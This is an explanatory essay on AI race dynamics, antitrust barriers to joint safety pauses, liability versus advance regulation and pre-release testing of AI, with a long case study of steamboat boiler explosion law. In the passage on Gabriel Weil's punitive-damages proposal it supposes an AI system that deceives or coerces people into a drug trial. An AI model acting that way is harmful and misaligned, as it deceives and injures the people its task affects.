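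*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the usual view that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the danger to the racer too, that the rewards may be smaller than people think, and that racing provokes the other side to race. If so, firms mainly need reassurance about each other's plans, and the threat of punishment matters less. But a firm that expects an enormous reward will probably race anyway.

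Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks firms will be careful without an agreement. According to Clubic, he argues that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so developers that don't fix their models' behaviour will fall behind. As with water heaters, that pressure does little to protect people other than the buyers.

Racing also makes cheating harder to detect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. A pact among the leading firms would not bind the other programmes.

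### What AI firms would need

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start from the premise that a race to the bottom on safety is a "collective action problem" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). All the firms would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

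They thought a firm was more likely to cooperate if it trusted the others to do so and expected to gain a lot when everyone was careful. They also thought it would help if the firm expected to lose little by being careful alone, to gain little by being careless while its rivals were careful, and to suffer if everyone was careless.

A shared reputation makes agreement easier to sustain, because one firm's carelessness then hurts the whole industry. A race with one winner makes it harder, since a firm may lose everything by being careful alone or win everything by cheating. The conditions for agreement are useful for judging whether a particular change would help, but not for determining how much trust is enough or how small the gain from cheating has to be.

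### When an agreement to be careful looks like a cartel

Even if firms solved all these problems, their agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause in developing AI may look like one.

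Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows that the legal risk of a pause depends heavily on its design. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each firm decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but no firm can count on the others to stop. A formal contract to pause carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's products.

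Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, including commitments, notices to rivals, verification, and penalties for defecting, also help to prove that the firms have an agreement. The repeated game requires the same features, so the firms' lawyers are most likely to advise against the arrangement that is most likely to keep the firms careful.

Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' loss.

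Other lawyers are more hopeful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that agreements to prevent catastrophes increase output and are lawful as a necessary part of a legitimate joint effort, according to Clubic. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks AI companies created much of their own trouble by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a by-product.

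Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timetable. The research plan carries less legal risk, but it leaves every firm free to race.

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI progress. He argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with what the models could do. He asked the government for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss some kinds of safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

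Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down. They object to rivals agreeing to do so, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* compares the companies to four carmakers. Each may choose to add a safety feature before releasing its next model, but they may not agree that none will build a faster car for several years.

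Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also said his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. But the threat of antitrust suits can deter firms even if the plaintiffs lose.

### What the competition authorities have said

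American officials offered little written guidance on the subject. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral that is critical of the AI companies, says the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into replacing them. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

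Amodei's request for a waiver drew criticism. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. In his view, they were asking for barriers against newcomers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, which reports his remarks, also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

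Theory gives this suspicion some support. The threshold 1 − 1/*n* rises with every new firm, so members of a safety agreement have a reason to keep newcomers out, whether they sincerely care about safety or only about profits.

Several current and former officials think existing law already allows enough collaboration on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who by September headed the antitrust division, as promising a meeting to any leading AI developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about a flaw in their models. The statement does not settle whether they could agree on how fast to develop those models. New guidance would bind only the agencies, though courts might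 find it persuasive in cases brought by states or private plaintiffs.

Congress could go further by granting an antitrust exemption. Senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

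Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doesn't name them or say how many there were, so it is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. One expert argued that the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe, and that the state should set rules in advance. Felstead thinks a statute would also be the cleanest solution to the legal problem. If Congress required developers to stop when a model became too dangerous, those that stopped at the same time would be obeying the law and could hardly be accused of conspiring.

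## The case for rules set in advance by the state

Supporters of rules set in advance would want a law requiring AI developers to stop work on dangerous models even if antitrust law allowed the developers to agree among themselves to stop. In their view, accident law acts too late to prevent the worst accidents, and firms that make such agreements will put protecting their industry ahead of protecting strangers. An inspector can close a plant that lacks a safety system before anyone is hurt, whether or not its owner could pay for the damage a disaster would cause.

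### Four tests

Shavell's four tests for choosing between courts and regulators concern knowledge, the ability to pay, the chance of being sued and running costs.

A firm knows its own machinery better than a regulator does, so comparing their knowledge usually favours liability. But a regulator can collect accident reports from every plant in the country, or pay for research on a chemical that no single firm would fund. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) assumes that each firm knows its own circumstances and that only the regulator knows something about the danger common to all firms. Firms that underestimate this common danger take too little care, even if they expect to pay for every accident.

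Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when a firm is too poor to pay for the harm it causes or is hard to sue, since an inspector can still require it to take precautions. Victims often don't sue when the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace to its source. Courts tend to cost less to run, because they deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to visit every plant.

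### Firms that cannot pay or escape a lawsuit

The chemical firm in the case for accident law bought a $1 million safety system because halving its 2% yearly chance of a $200 million accident saved it $2 million a year in expected damages. Now suppose the firm has only $60 million, well below the $100 million threshold found earlier. Because it can't lose more than $60 million, the system cuts its expected yearly loss from $1.2 million (2% of $60 million) to $0.6 million. The $0.6 million saving is less than the system's $1 million cost, so the firm doesn't buy it.

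Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that poor firms are more careful under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A firm that installs the system has taken due care and owes nothing if an accident still happens. Buying the system therefore removes the firm's 2% chance of having to pay, instead of halving it. For the firm with $60 million, this is worth $1.2 million a year, so it buys the system. The threshold for buying it falls from $100 million to $50 million, because 2% of $50 million is $1 million.

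As with negligence in general, a court must be able to judge the firm's care, and the neighbours bear the remaining harm, which here averages $2 million a year.

A rich firm may also leave the system out if it expects to escape a lawsuit. Suppose the firm can pay the full $200 million but victims would sue successfully only 40% of the time. Under strict liability, the system saves the firm 40% of $2 million, or $0.8 million, which is still less than the system costs.

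| The firm's position | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Has $200 million, victims always sue | $2 million | $4 million |
| Has $60 million, victims always sue | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Has $200 million, victims sue 40% of the time | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Has $60 million, victims sue 40% of the time | $0.24 million | $0.48 million |

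The firm buys the system wherever the saving exceeds $1 million. The table favors negligence because it assumes that victims are as likely to win under either rule, even though under negligence they must also prove that the firm was careless. If that cut their chance of winning from 40% to 20%, the rich firm would save only $0.8 million and would not buy the system under negligence either.

Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by raising the awards. If victims succeed 40% of the time, an award of $500 million in each successful case makes the firm expect to pay $200 million per accident. But higher awards would make the shortage of money worse, because a firm under strict liability would then need $250 million, instead of $100 million, before it bought the system.

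*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models before release, makes similar complaints about liability for AI. It argues that victims would struggle to prove negligence because nobody understands the models well, and that the largest harms would bankrupt the companies responsible. It adds that courts seldom penalise a firm that follows industry practice, so developers have little reason to invent better safety methods. Strict liability would answer the objections about proof and industry practice, but it would not help a bankrupt company compensate its victims.

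### Why a safety rule still needs liability

A rule that required the safety system would work on both the firm with $60 million and the firm that expected to escape a lawsuit. But plants differ, and the regulator may not know which ones are the most dangerous. In Shavell's model, he can set only one standard for everyone, and his best choice is the level of care that suits a plant of average danger, so safer plants spend too much on safety and more dangerous ones spend too little.

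Liability lets each firm use what it knows to decide how much care to take, but gives it too little incentive to take care. In the notation used earlier, a firm that pays for all the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. If *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the firm's wealth, it instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*). The firm then acts as if the harm were smaller than it is. Firms with more dangerous plants still tend to take more care, as long as the harm doesn't exceed what they can pay.

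Suppose an accident would do $150 million of damage at a plant in the countryside and $800 million at a plant near a town. Both owners can pay in full, but victims would sue successfully only 40% of the time. Each owner could buy the second safety system from the earlier example, which costs another $1.5 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The country plant should have one system and the town plant two. The regulator knows that the plants differ but can't tell which is which.

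| Arrangement | Country plant | Town plant | Yearly cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | no system | two systems | $9.5 million |
| A rule requiring one system, without liability | one system | one system | $11.5 million |
| A rule requiring two systems, without liability | two systems | two systems | $9.75 million |
| A rule requiring one system, with strict liability | one system | two systems | $9 million |

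The country plant buys no systems if liability is the only control. A regulator who can't rely on liability does best to require two systems at every plant, which is wasteful at the country plant. If he can rely on liability to make the town plant buy its second system, he can require only one.

Shavell's general result is similar. Liability alone is best if every firm can pay and victims always sue. If liability is so weak that no firm would do more than the rule requires, it adds nothing to regulation. Between these extremes, using both is best, usually with a looser standard than regulation alone would need. However, the model includes only the costs of care and harm, and a society that uses both systems also has to pay for inspectors and courts.

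### Repairing liability instead

Supporters of liability can reply that the state should strengthen firms' incentives and let them choose their own precautions. The state could require firms to have a minimum amount of money before they run a dangerous plant. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could easily pay for the average harm they do. With one safety system, the original chemical plant does $2 million of expected harm a year. A careful firm with $60 million might willingly pay that much every year, but a $200 million minimum would exclude it. Shavell also considers making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, which helps if the parent has money and can control what the subsidiary does. The state could also require insurance, though this risks moral hazard.

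Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, propose taxing firms for the risk of damage they could not pay for. They developed the idea for deepwater oil drilling after the 2010 BP spill. A single lead firm would be strictly liable for all the damage, with no cap, and would have to show that it had the money or insurance to cover most disasters. They suggest requiring $20 billion for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the size of the fund that BP set up. At the time, American law usually required offshore operators to show only $10 million to $35 million. Each firm would also pay a yearly tax equal to the expected harm that it could not pay for.

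For the chemical firm with $60 million, the tax would cover the $140 million that the firm could not pay. The firm would owe $2.8 million a year in tax without the safety system and $1.4 million with it. The system would therefore save the firm $1.4 million in tax and $0.6 million in expected damages, a total of $2 million, so the firm would buy it.

This works only if the tax falls when the firm installs the system. A flat tax of $2.8 million would leave the firm with its old saving of $0.6 million and no reason to install it. Someone therefore has to judge how dangerous each plant is, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that the government may be bad at this. They suggest asking insurers or rival firms to bid for the duty to pay 5% of any damage beyond what the firm could pay. The tax would be based on twenty times the lowest bid. A fair bid to cover the chemical firm without the system would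 be $140,000.

These auctions have their own weaknesses. The lowest bidder may be the one who most underestimates the danger. A bidder who could not pay 5% of the worst loss would also bid too little, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Nobody would expect to pay for a disaster that left no functioning courts, so bids to cover one would be worthless.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer taxes to safety rules because they think regulators are underpaid, know less than the firms they regulate, and face political pressure. Even so, they would keep safety regulation for nuclear power and other very dangerous activities. They also accept that money can't make up for some losses, such as deaths, and that markets and liability aren't enough to prevent these losses.

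Another solution, proposed by Gabriel Weil, is to collect the money for a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to one. In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The victims' injuries are limited, but the case reveals a fault that could have led to something far worse. The court would add punitive damages for the disaster that the developer risked and could not have paid for.

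Punitive damages work in the chemical example if small accidents give enough warning. Suppose the plant also has leaks that do $5 million of damage, in 10% of years without the safety system and 5% with it. Without the system, the expected harm that the firm with $60 million could not pay for is $2.8 million a year. Dividing this by the 10% chance of a leak gives punitive damages of $28 million per leak. With the system, dividing $1.4 million by 5% gives the same amount. Each leak now costs the firm $33 million, which it can afford, and the system saves it $2.25 million a year.

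If leaks were ten times rarer, the punitive damages would have to be $280 million, and the firm could not pay them. Weil's method also gives firms a poor incentive if small accidents have different causes from large ones, because a firm could stop the leaks and do nothing about explosions. A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is the kind of judgement supporters of liability hoped to avoid. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would need a change in the law.

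### Testing AI systems before release

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows how dangerous its product is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its product is and is more optimistic about it than the rest of society. In their model, a single developer that has built an AI system first decides whether to release it to everyone or let a limited number of people try it, which may reveal how much harm it does. The developer later decides whether to sell the system widely or withdraw it. Each additional user adds a little harm to every household, including those that don't use the system.

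The developer weighs its revenue against the harm it suffers itself. Suppose a million households would each pay $100 for the system. Society should want them all to have it only if each household loses less than about $100 from the others' use. If the developer suffers as much harm as one household, it will sell to all of them as long as its own loss is less than its $100 million in revenue. A developer that suffers no harm will sell regardless of how much the system harms others.

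A developer in this model may still test its system voluntarily. When the danger is low, immediate release is best for everyone. When the danger is so high that the developer fears for itself, it tests first. At intermediate levels of danger, it releases the system immediately, although society would be better off with a test. Guerreiro and his colleagues interpret Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as voluntary testing of this kind.

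A bold first release does limited damage if the developer can withdraw the system later. But the first decision is final when nobody can undo the release, as when a company publishes a model that anyone can copy. Society should then allow the system if its expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, and forbid it otherwise. The developer still considers only its own small share of the harm, so it releases many systems that society should forbid. This theoretical model leaves out tests inside the company, which could reveal some dangers before an irreversible release.

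Liability for all the harm would solve the problem if the developer and society agreed about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay too little. Suppose the chemical firm has plenty of money and victims always sue, but its owner believes that the chance of an accident is 0.8% without the safety system and 0.4% with it. He expects the system to save $0.8 million, so he leaves it out, just as he would if victims sued only 40% of the time. A tax set in advance could correct for his optimism, but the authority would need to know what he believed, and he would pretend to be worried if that lowered his tax.

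In the 2026 model, the best policy is for a regulator to limit the first release to a test and then use the results to decide whether to approve the system. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes, and the policy works even if the developer could not pay for the harm. This result depends on judging the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If developers are right about the risk and the regulator overestimates it, the policy keeps useful systems off the market.

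The case for approval alone is also weaker in earlier versions of the paper. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), the developer chooses how novel to make its system, and more novel systems are more uncertain. Approval prevents harmful releases, but the developer still tends to build riskier systems than society would like. The regulator could threaten to reject all such systems, but the threat is not credible because the regulator would do better to approve a useful one once the developer has built it.

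Testing can also justify developing more novel systems. In a numerical example, society would choose a novelty of 0.16 if it had to release the system to everyone at once, but 10.7 if it could test first and withdraw a harmful system. The unregulated developer chooses 0.6 and releases without testing. The figure with testing is so high partly because the example assumes that a test fully reveals the harm.

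In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if the developer's liability was limited. Approval seems to be enough on its own only when the developer has already decided what to build. Before that decision, liability is also useful because it affects what the developer chooses.

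A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist, the general-purpose company can do less safety work and leave the specialist to meet the standard. In one worked example, such a rule made the final product less safe than no rule at all in two of three fields. Regulating only the general-purpose company improved safety slightly in all three.

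### When courts punish careful firms

Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that rules set in advance can encourage useful work as well as restrain firms. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm that fears a wrong verdict may stay out of a business. Society loses when that business would have benefited people who don't pay for it.

Suppose a careful firm would earn $0.8 million a year after paying for its safety system, and its product would bring $10 million of benefits a year to people who don't pay for it. The firm would still have a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million in damage, which is an expected harm of $2 million. Under a negligence rule, it should owe nothing because it was careful. But if courts wrongly find it careless after half of all accidents, it expects to pay $1 million a year and stays out of the business.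 Society then loses a net benefit of $8.8 million a year.

A regulator could inspect the firm in advance and certify that it meets a safety standard. If certification protected the firm from wrong verdicts, the firm would enter the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce the damages. Ball's plan to shield certified AI developers from lawsuits over misuse follows similar reasoning.

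A shield from lawsuits is hard to combine with Shavell's case for using both systems, because it removes the threat that makes the most dangerous plants do more than the rule requires. A shield makes sense where wrong verdicts keep useful firms out of the market and inspectors make fewer mistakes than courts, but it would do harm where the main danger is that firms take too little care.

### Technologies that should not be sold

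A firm can obey every safety rule and still do more harm than good. Suppose the chemical firm with $60 million earns $2 million a year before safety and accident costs. It installs the system the law requires for $1 million, expects to pay $0.6 million in damages, and keeps $0.4 million. But its accidents cause an average of $2 million in harm a year, so society would be $1 million a year better off without the plant. Shavell warns that safety regulation doesn't correct this, because a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

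Either a tax on the remaining harm or a ban would close the plant. A ban is simpler if no affordable precaution could make a technology worth its risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think bans are often a mistake, and give deepwater drilling as an example of a dangerous activity that may be worth keeping.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states should keep an AI product off the market until its developer fully understands its possible harms, including any threat to human survival. It borrows a principle from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1995 Nuclear Tests case, that the party whose activity creates a danger should have to prove the activity safe because that party holds most of the information. Applied literally, a requirement of full understanding could amount to an indefinite ban. It would be stricter than the law on medicines, which doctors often use without knowing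 exactly how they work.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks under different kinds of access. By its figures for June 2026, the most advanced models were clearly acceptable only if their developers kept them for internal use. These figures are weak grounds for a permanent ban on sales, because the paper calls them illustrative and says that audited safeguards could make some outside access acceptable.

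Others would stop the work earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for an international ban on developing AI that surpasses humans, because they expect it to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would let governments jointly develop the most advanced AI in one secure institution and forbid anyone else from developing it. This would remove the commercial race, but the governments running the project would also have to judge its safety, as the Soviet state did at Chernobyl.

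## Whether markets make a technology safer over time: steamboats and leaded petrol

Safety rules and bans are harder to justify if a dangerous technology becomes safe without them, as makers learn from accidents and customers avoid the worst products. Supporters of markets expect this, and American steamboats are one of their better examples, because the boats ran for about a quarter of a century with hardly any safety law and their accidents were too violent to go unreported. Leaded petrol is a much worse example, because it did slow damage for about fifty years before anyone measured the harm across a whole population.

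### Boilers on the western rivers

The first steamboat on the Mississippi reached New Orleans in January 1812, and within twenty years every town on the river depended on steamboats for trade, according to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019). The first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up over the next three decades on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries), compared with 45 in the rest of the country.

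In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain why most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at each stop because raising steam again took time. The water level then fell, the fire heated bare metal, and the weakened boiler could burst. The engineers in charge, some of whom had apprenticed for only three months, knew from experience that low water was dangerous but did not understand why.

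On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The boat was known as the fastest on the river, and White says it was unusually full that day because people hoped to see its speed. One man had left the boat in protest at the crew's carelessness. White puts the deaths at 81, while Langlois and colleagues put them at 151. They also put that year's deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers at about 280, so the count used for this one boat can change the death rate for the whole year.

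### A law that relied on the courts

Congress responded within three months with the first federal safety law. The Act of 1838 required boiler inspections every six months but set no standard for passing them. According to Mashaw (2008), a history of early American administration, a boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector and then paid the inspector $5. Since boats travelled long distances, an owner could look for a lenient inspector in any of several ports, and the inspectors competed for the fees.

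The rest of the Act mostly strengthened accident law. Courts were to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. So the Act tested both liability and inspection, and neither worked well. Langlois and colleagues report that few victims sued, partly because the typical owner was too poor to pay. Some may have had no claim, since Mashaw notes that not every state clearly allowed the family of a dead passenger to sue. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled later.

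In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported that the rule on negligence had driven many responsible owners out of the business. If he was right, the courts were discouraging careful firms, but his evidence was what customs officials and others had told him, and it is odd that owners would leave because of lawsuits that hardly anyone brought. Burke still preferred liability to detailed regulation. He wanted to let families sue everywhere, make shareholders pay when their company could not, and rely on insurers to demand safer boats. But marine insurers had already stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842, although insurers of boilers on land later did much better.

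### Were the boats getting safer?

A different Burke, the historian John G. Burke, gave the standard account of this period in a 1966 article, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*. As Langlois and colleagues summarise it, Americans at first trusted the owners' self-interest to protect the public. As deaths mounted, public anger and scientists' advice overcame that belief, and the government stepped in. Burke also thought that doubts about the government's constitutional powers had delayed regulation. Mashaw finds this weakly supported, because Congress hardly raised such doubts when it passed the two main Acts.

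Langlois and colleagues dispute that the market was failing. A rising number of deaths does not show that boats were becoming more dangerous if people were also travelling much more. They measured the risk from a corrected list of explosions compiled by Denault and from estimates of the miles travelled by passengers and crew. Boiler explosions caused 0.60 deaths per million person-miles in 1825, 0.084 in 1851 and 0.040 in 1860.

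Multiplying each rate by the mileage gives the number of deaths. In 1825 passengers and crew travelled about 50 million miles, and 30 of them died in explosions. In 1851 they travelled about 1,790 million miles, and 150 died. The risk per mile fell by 86%, but traffic grew 36-fold, so explosions killed five times as many people.

Starting from 1825 makes the trend look better, though, because the rate varied so much. It was 0.04 in 1827, 1.15 in 1830 and 0.02 in 1832. Averages over several years, calculated from the same figures, are a fairer guide.

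| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3.4 | 18 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 1847–51 | 13.6 | 163 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 5.9 | 72 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

On these averages, the death rate per mile only halved before the Act of 1852, and yearly deaths rose ninefold. Explosions per mile fell by more than three quarters, but the average explosion killed twelve people in the later period, up from five, probably because the boats were larger and more crowded.

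Boilers were becoming safer, as Langlois and colleagues argue, but the death toll was still growing, as Burke argued, so the boats lacked safety stability. They also lacked institutional stability, since Congress changed the law after the *Moselle* and again in 1852. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter's view that the shock of individual disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of risk. White also attributes the Acts to fear of sudden, random death, and sees no wider change in American attitudes to regulation.

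The risk from boiler explosions was not extraordinary by the standards of later transport. American railways killed 0.057 passengers per million passenger-miles in 1900, and cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s. The steamboat figures leave out fires, collisions and boats that sank after hitting submerged trees, so they understate the total danger of a journey.

### Who made the boilers safer?

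Much of the improvement before 1852 seems to have come from mechanics and boilermakers, who made many small changes to a design that had settled early. Several larger changes also came into wide use around 1850. The "doctor pump" had its own source of power and could feed water to the boilers while the boat was stopped. Clear glass gauges made the water level easier to see, and wrought iron replaced cast iron at the ends of the boilers.

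Langlois and colleagues also suggest that ownership affected safety, because a sole owner has more reason to train and supervise his crew than one of six partners does. Boats with five or more owners fell from 24% of the fleet in 1830 to 14% in 1860. But in their own table, the share first rose to 32% in 1840, and explosions per mile fell over that decade too, which weakens this explanation.

The market also had some help from the state. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about sixty people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Invention & Technology puts the planned cost at about $1,500 and calls the funding the first federal grant for private research. The researchers built test boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The tests showed that a gradual rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden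 surge, though many engineers had believed that only a surge could burst a boiler. The tests also disproved a theory that water inside a hot boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their statistics can't test the idea, since they don't measure who knew about the findings. The timing doesn't support it either. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people still disagreed about the causes of explosions a decade later. The findings didn't reach a wider public until 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts, so most of the earlier improvement must have come from people who had never read them.

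### The Act of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced the old inspections of passenger steamers with a much stricter system. Inspectors had to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, so that a weak boiler would leak or split without scalding anyone. For a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, the working limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure was 165. The Act also required enough feed water when the boat was stopped, because a shortage at such times had caused many explosions at docks.

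The inspectors now received salaries, and an owner could no longer avoid one district's repair order by going to another. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots every year and could revoke their licences. Mashaw reports that in one of the first cases, inspectors in Cincinnati suspended pilots who had failed to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog before a collision. Nine supervising inspectors heard appeals and met as a board to write further rules.

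Many eastern shipowners opposed regulation, but western steamboat owners wanted much of it. They asked the government to pay for inspections and pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest this may be because an owner who hired a cheap, unqualified engineer could undercut his competitors, and a licence requirement stopped all of them from doing so. If that was the motive, the owners lacked competitive stability and went to the state to get it.

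The first reports were favourable. After ten months the inspectors announced that explosions had fallen to a fifth of their earlier yearly rate and deaths had fallen by 75%, though they declined to say whether the law or luck was responsible. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter printed in Scientific American in August 1853, an engineer who had campaigned for the Act claimed that no passenger on the Mississippi or its tributaries had died since January, compared with more than 500 people killed in the same months of 1852. Denault lists about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the engineer was either counting other accidents too or exaggerating.

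### How much of the fall was due to the law?

A sharp drop after a terrible year is weak evidence that the law worked. Langlois and colleagues therefore tried to separate the law's effect from the trend already under way, using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They modelled the logarithm of each year's explosion rate as a function of the passage of time, the average age of the fleet, the crowding on board, and whether the Act of 1852 was in force.

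The Act cut the explosion rate by about 65% and the death rate by about 83%. Its coefficients are −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths, and because the model uses logarithms, these correspond to multiplying the rates by e^−1.049, or 0.35, and e^−1.755, or 0.17. The estimates are imprecise, and the published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 34% to 81% for the reduction in explosions. The Act of 1838 had no detectable effect.

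A second calculation projects the trend before 1852 forwards, to estimate what would have happened without the Act.

| Year | Expected explosions per million person-miles | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00950 | 0.00218 | 77% lower |
| 1860 | 0.00373 | 0.00216 | 42% lower |

The projection implies about 130 explosions over the eight years, but there were 47. If each of the roughly 83 explosions avoided would have killed twelve people, the Act saved about a thousand lives. The gap between the projected and actual rates narrows over time because the projected rate keeps falling while the actual rate barely changes. The Act may have brought forward improvements that the market would have made later, though a projection so far ahead is little more than a guess.

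The timing suggests that the law mattered. When Langlois and colleagues moved the supposed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect. But this doesn't rule out the new equipment as a cause. The average steamboat was only three or four years old, so pumps and gauges that builders adopted around 1850 could have spread through most of the fleet by the middle of the decade. The Act also required steam gauges, so its effect is hard to separate from the equipment's. A comparison with ferries, tugs and freight boats, which were exempt, would help, but Langlois and colleagues did not make one.

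The data are also thin, with 36 yearly observations, only eight of them from after the Act took effect. The paper is a first draft and contains some slips. The mileage for 1830 repeats the figure for 1828. A figure midway between those for 1829 and 1831 would lower the 1830 death rate from 1.15 to about 0.77. Two tables give slightly different explosion rates for 1854 and 1856. A test of whether the trend changed after 1852 seems to contain an arithmetical error. The paper reports a value of 5.31, but its inputs give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71.

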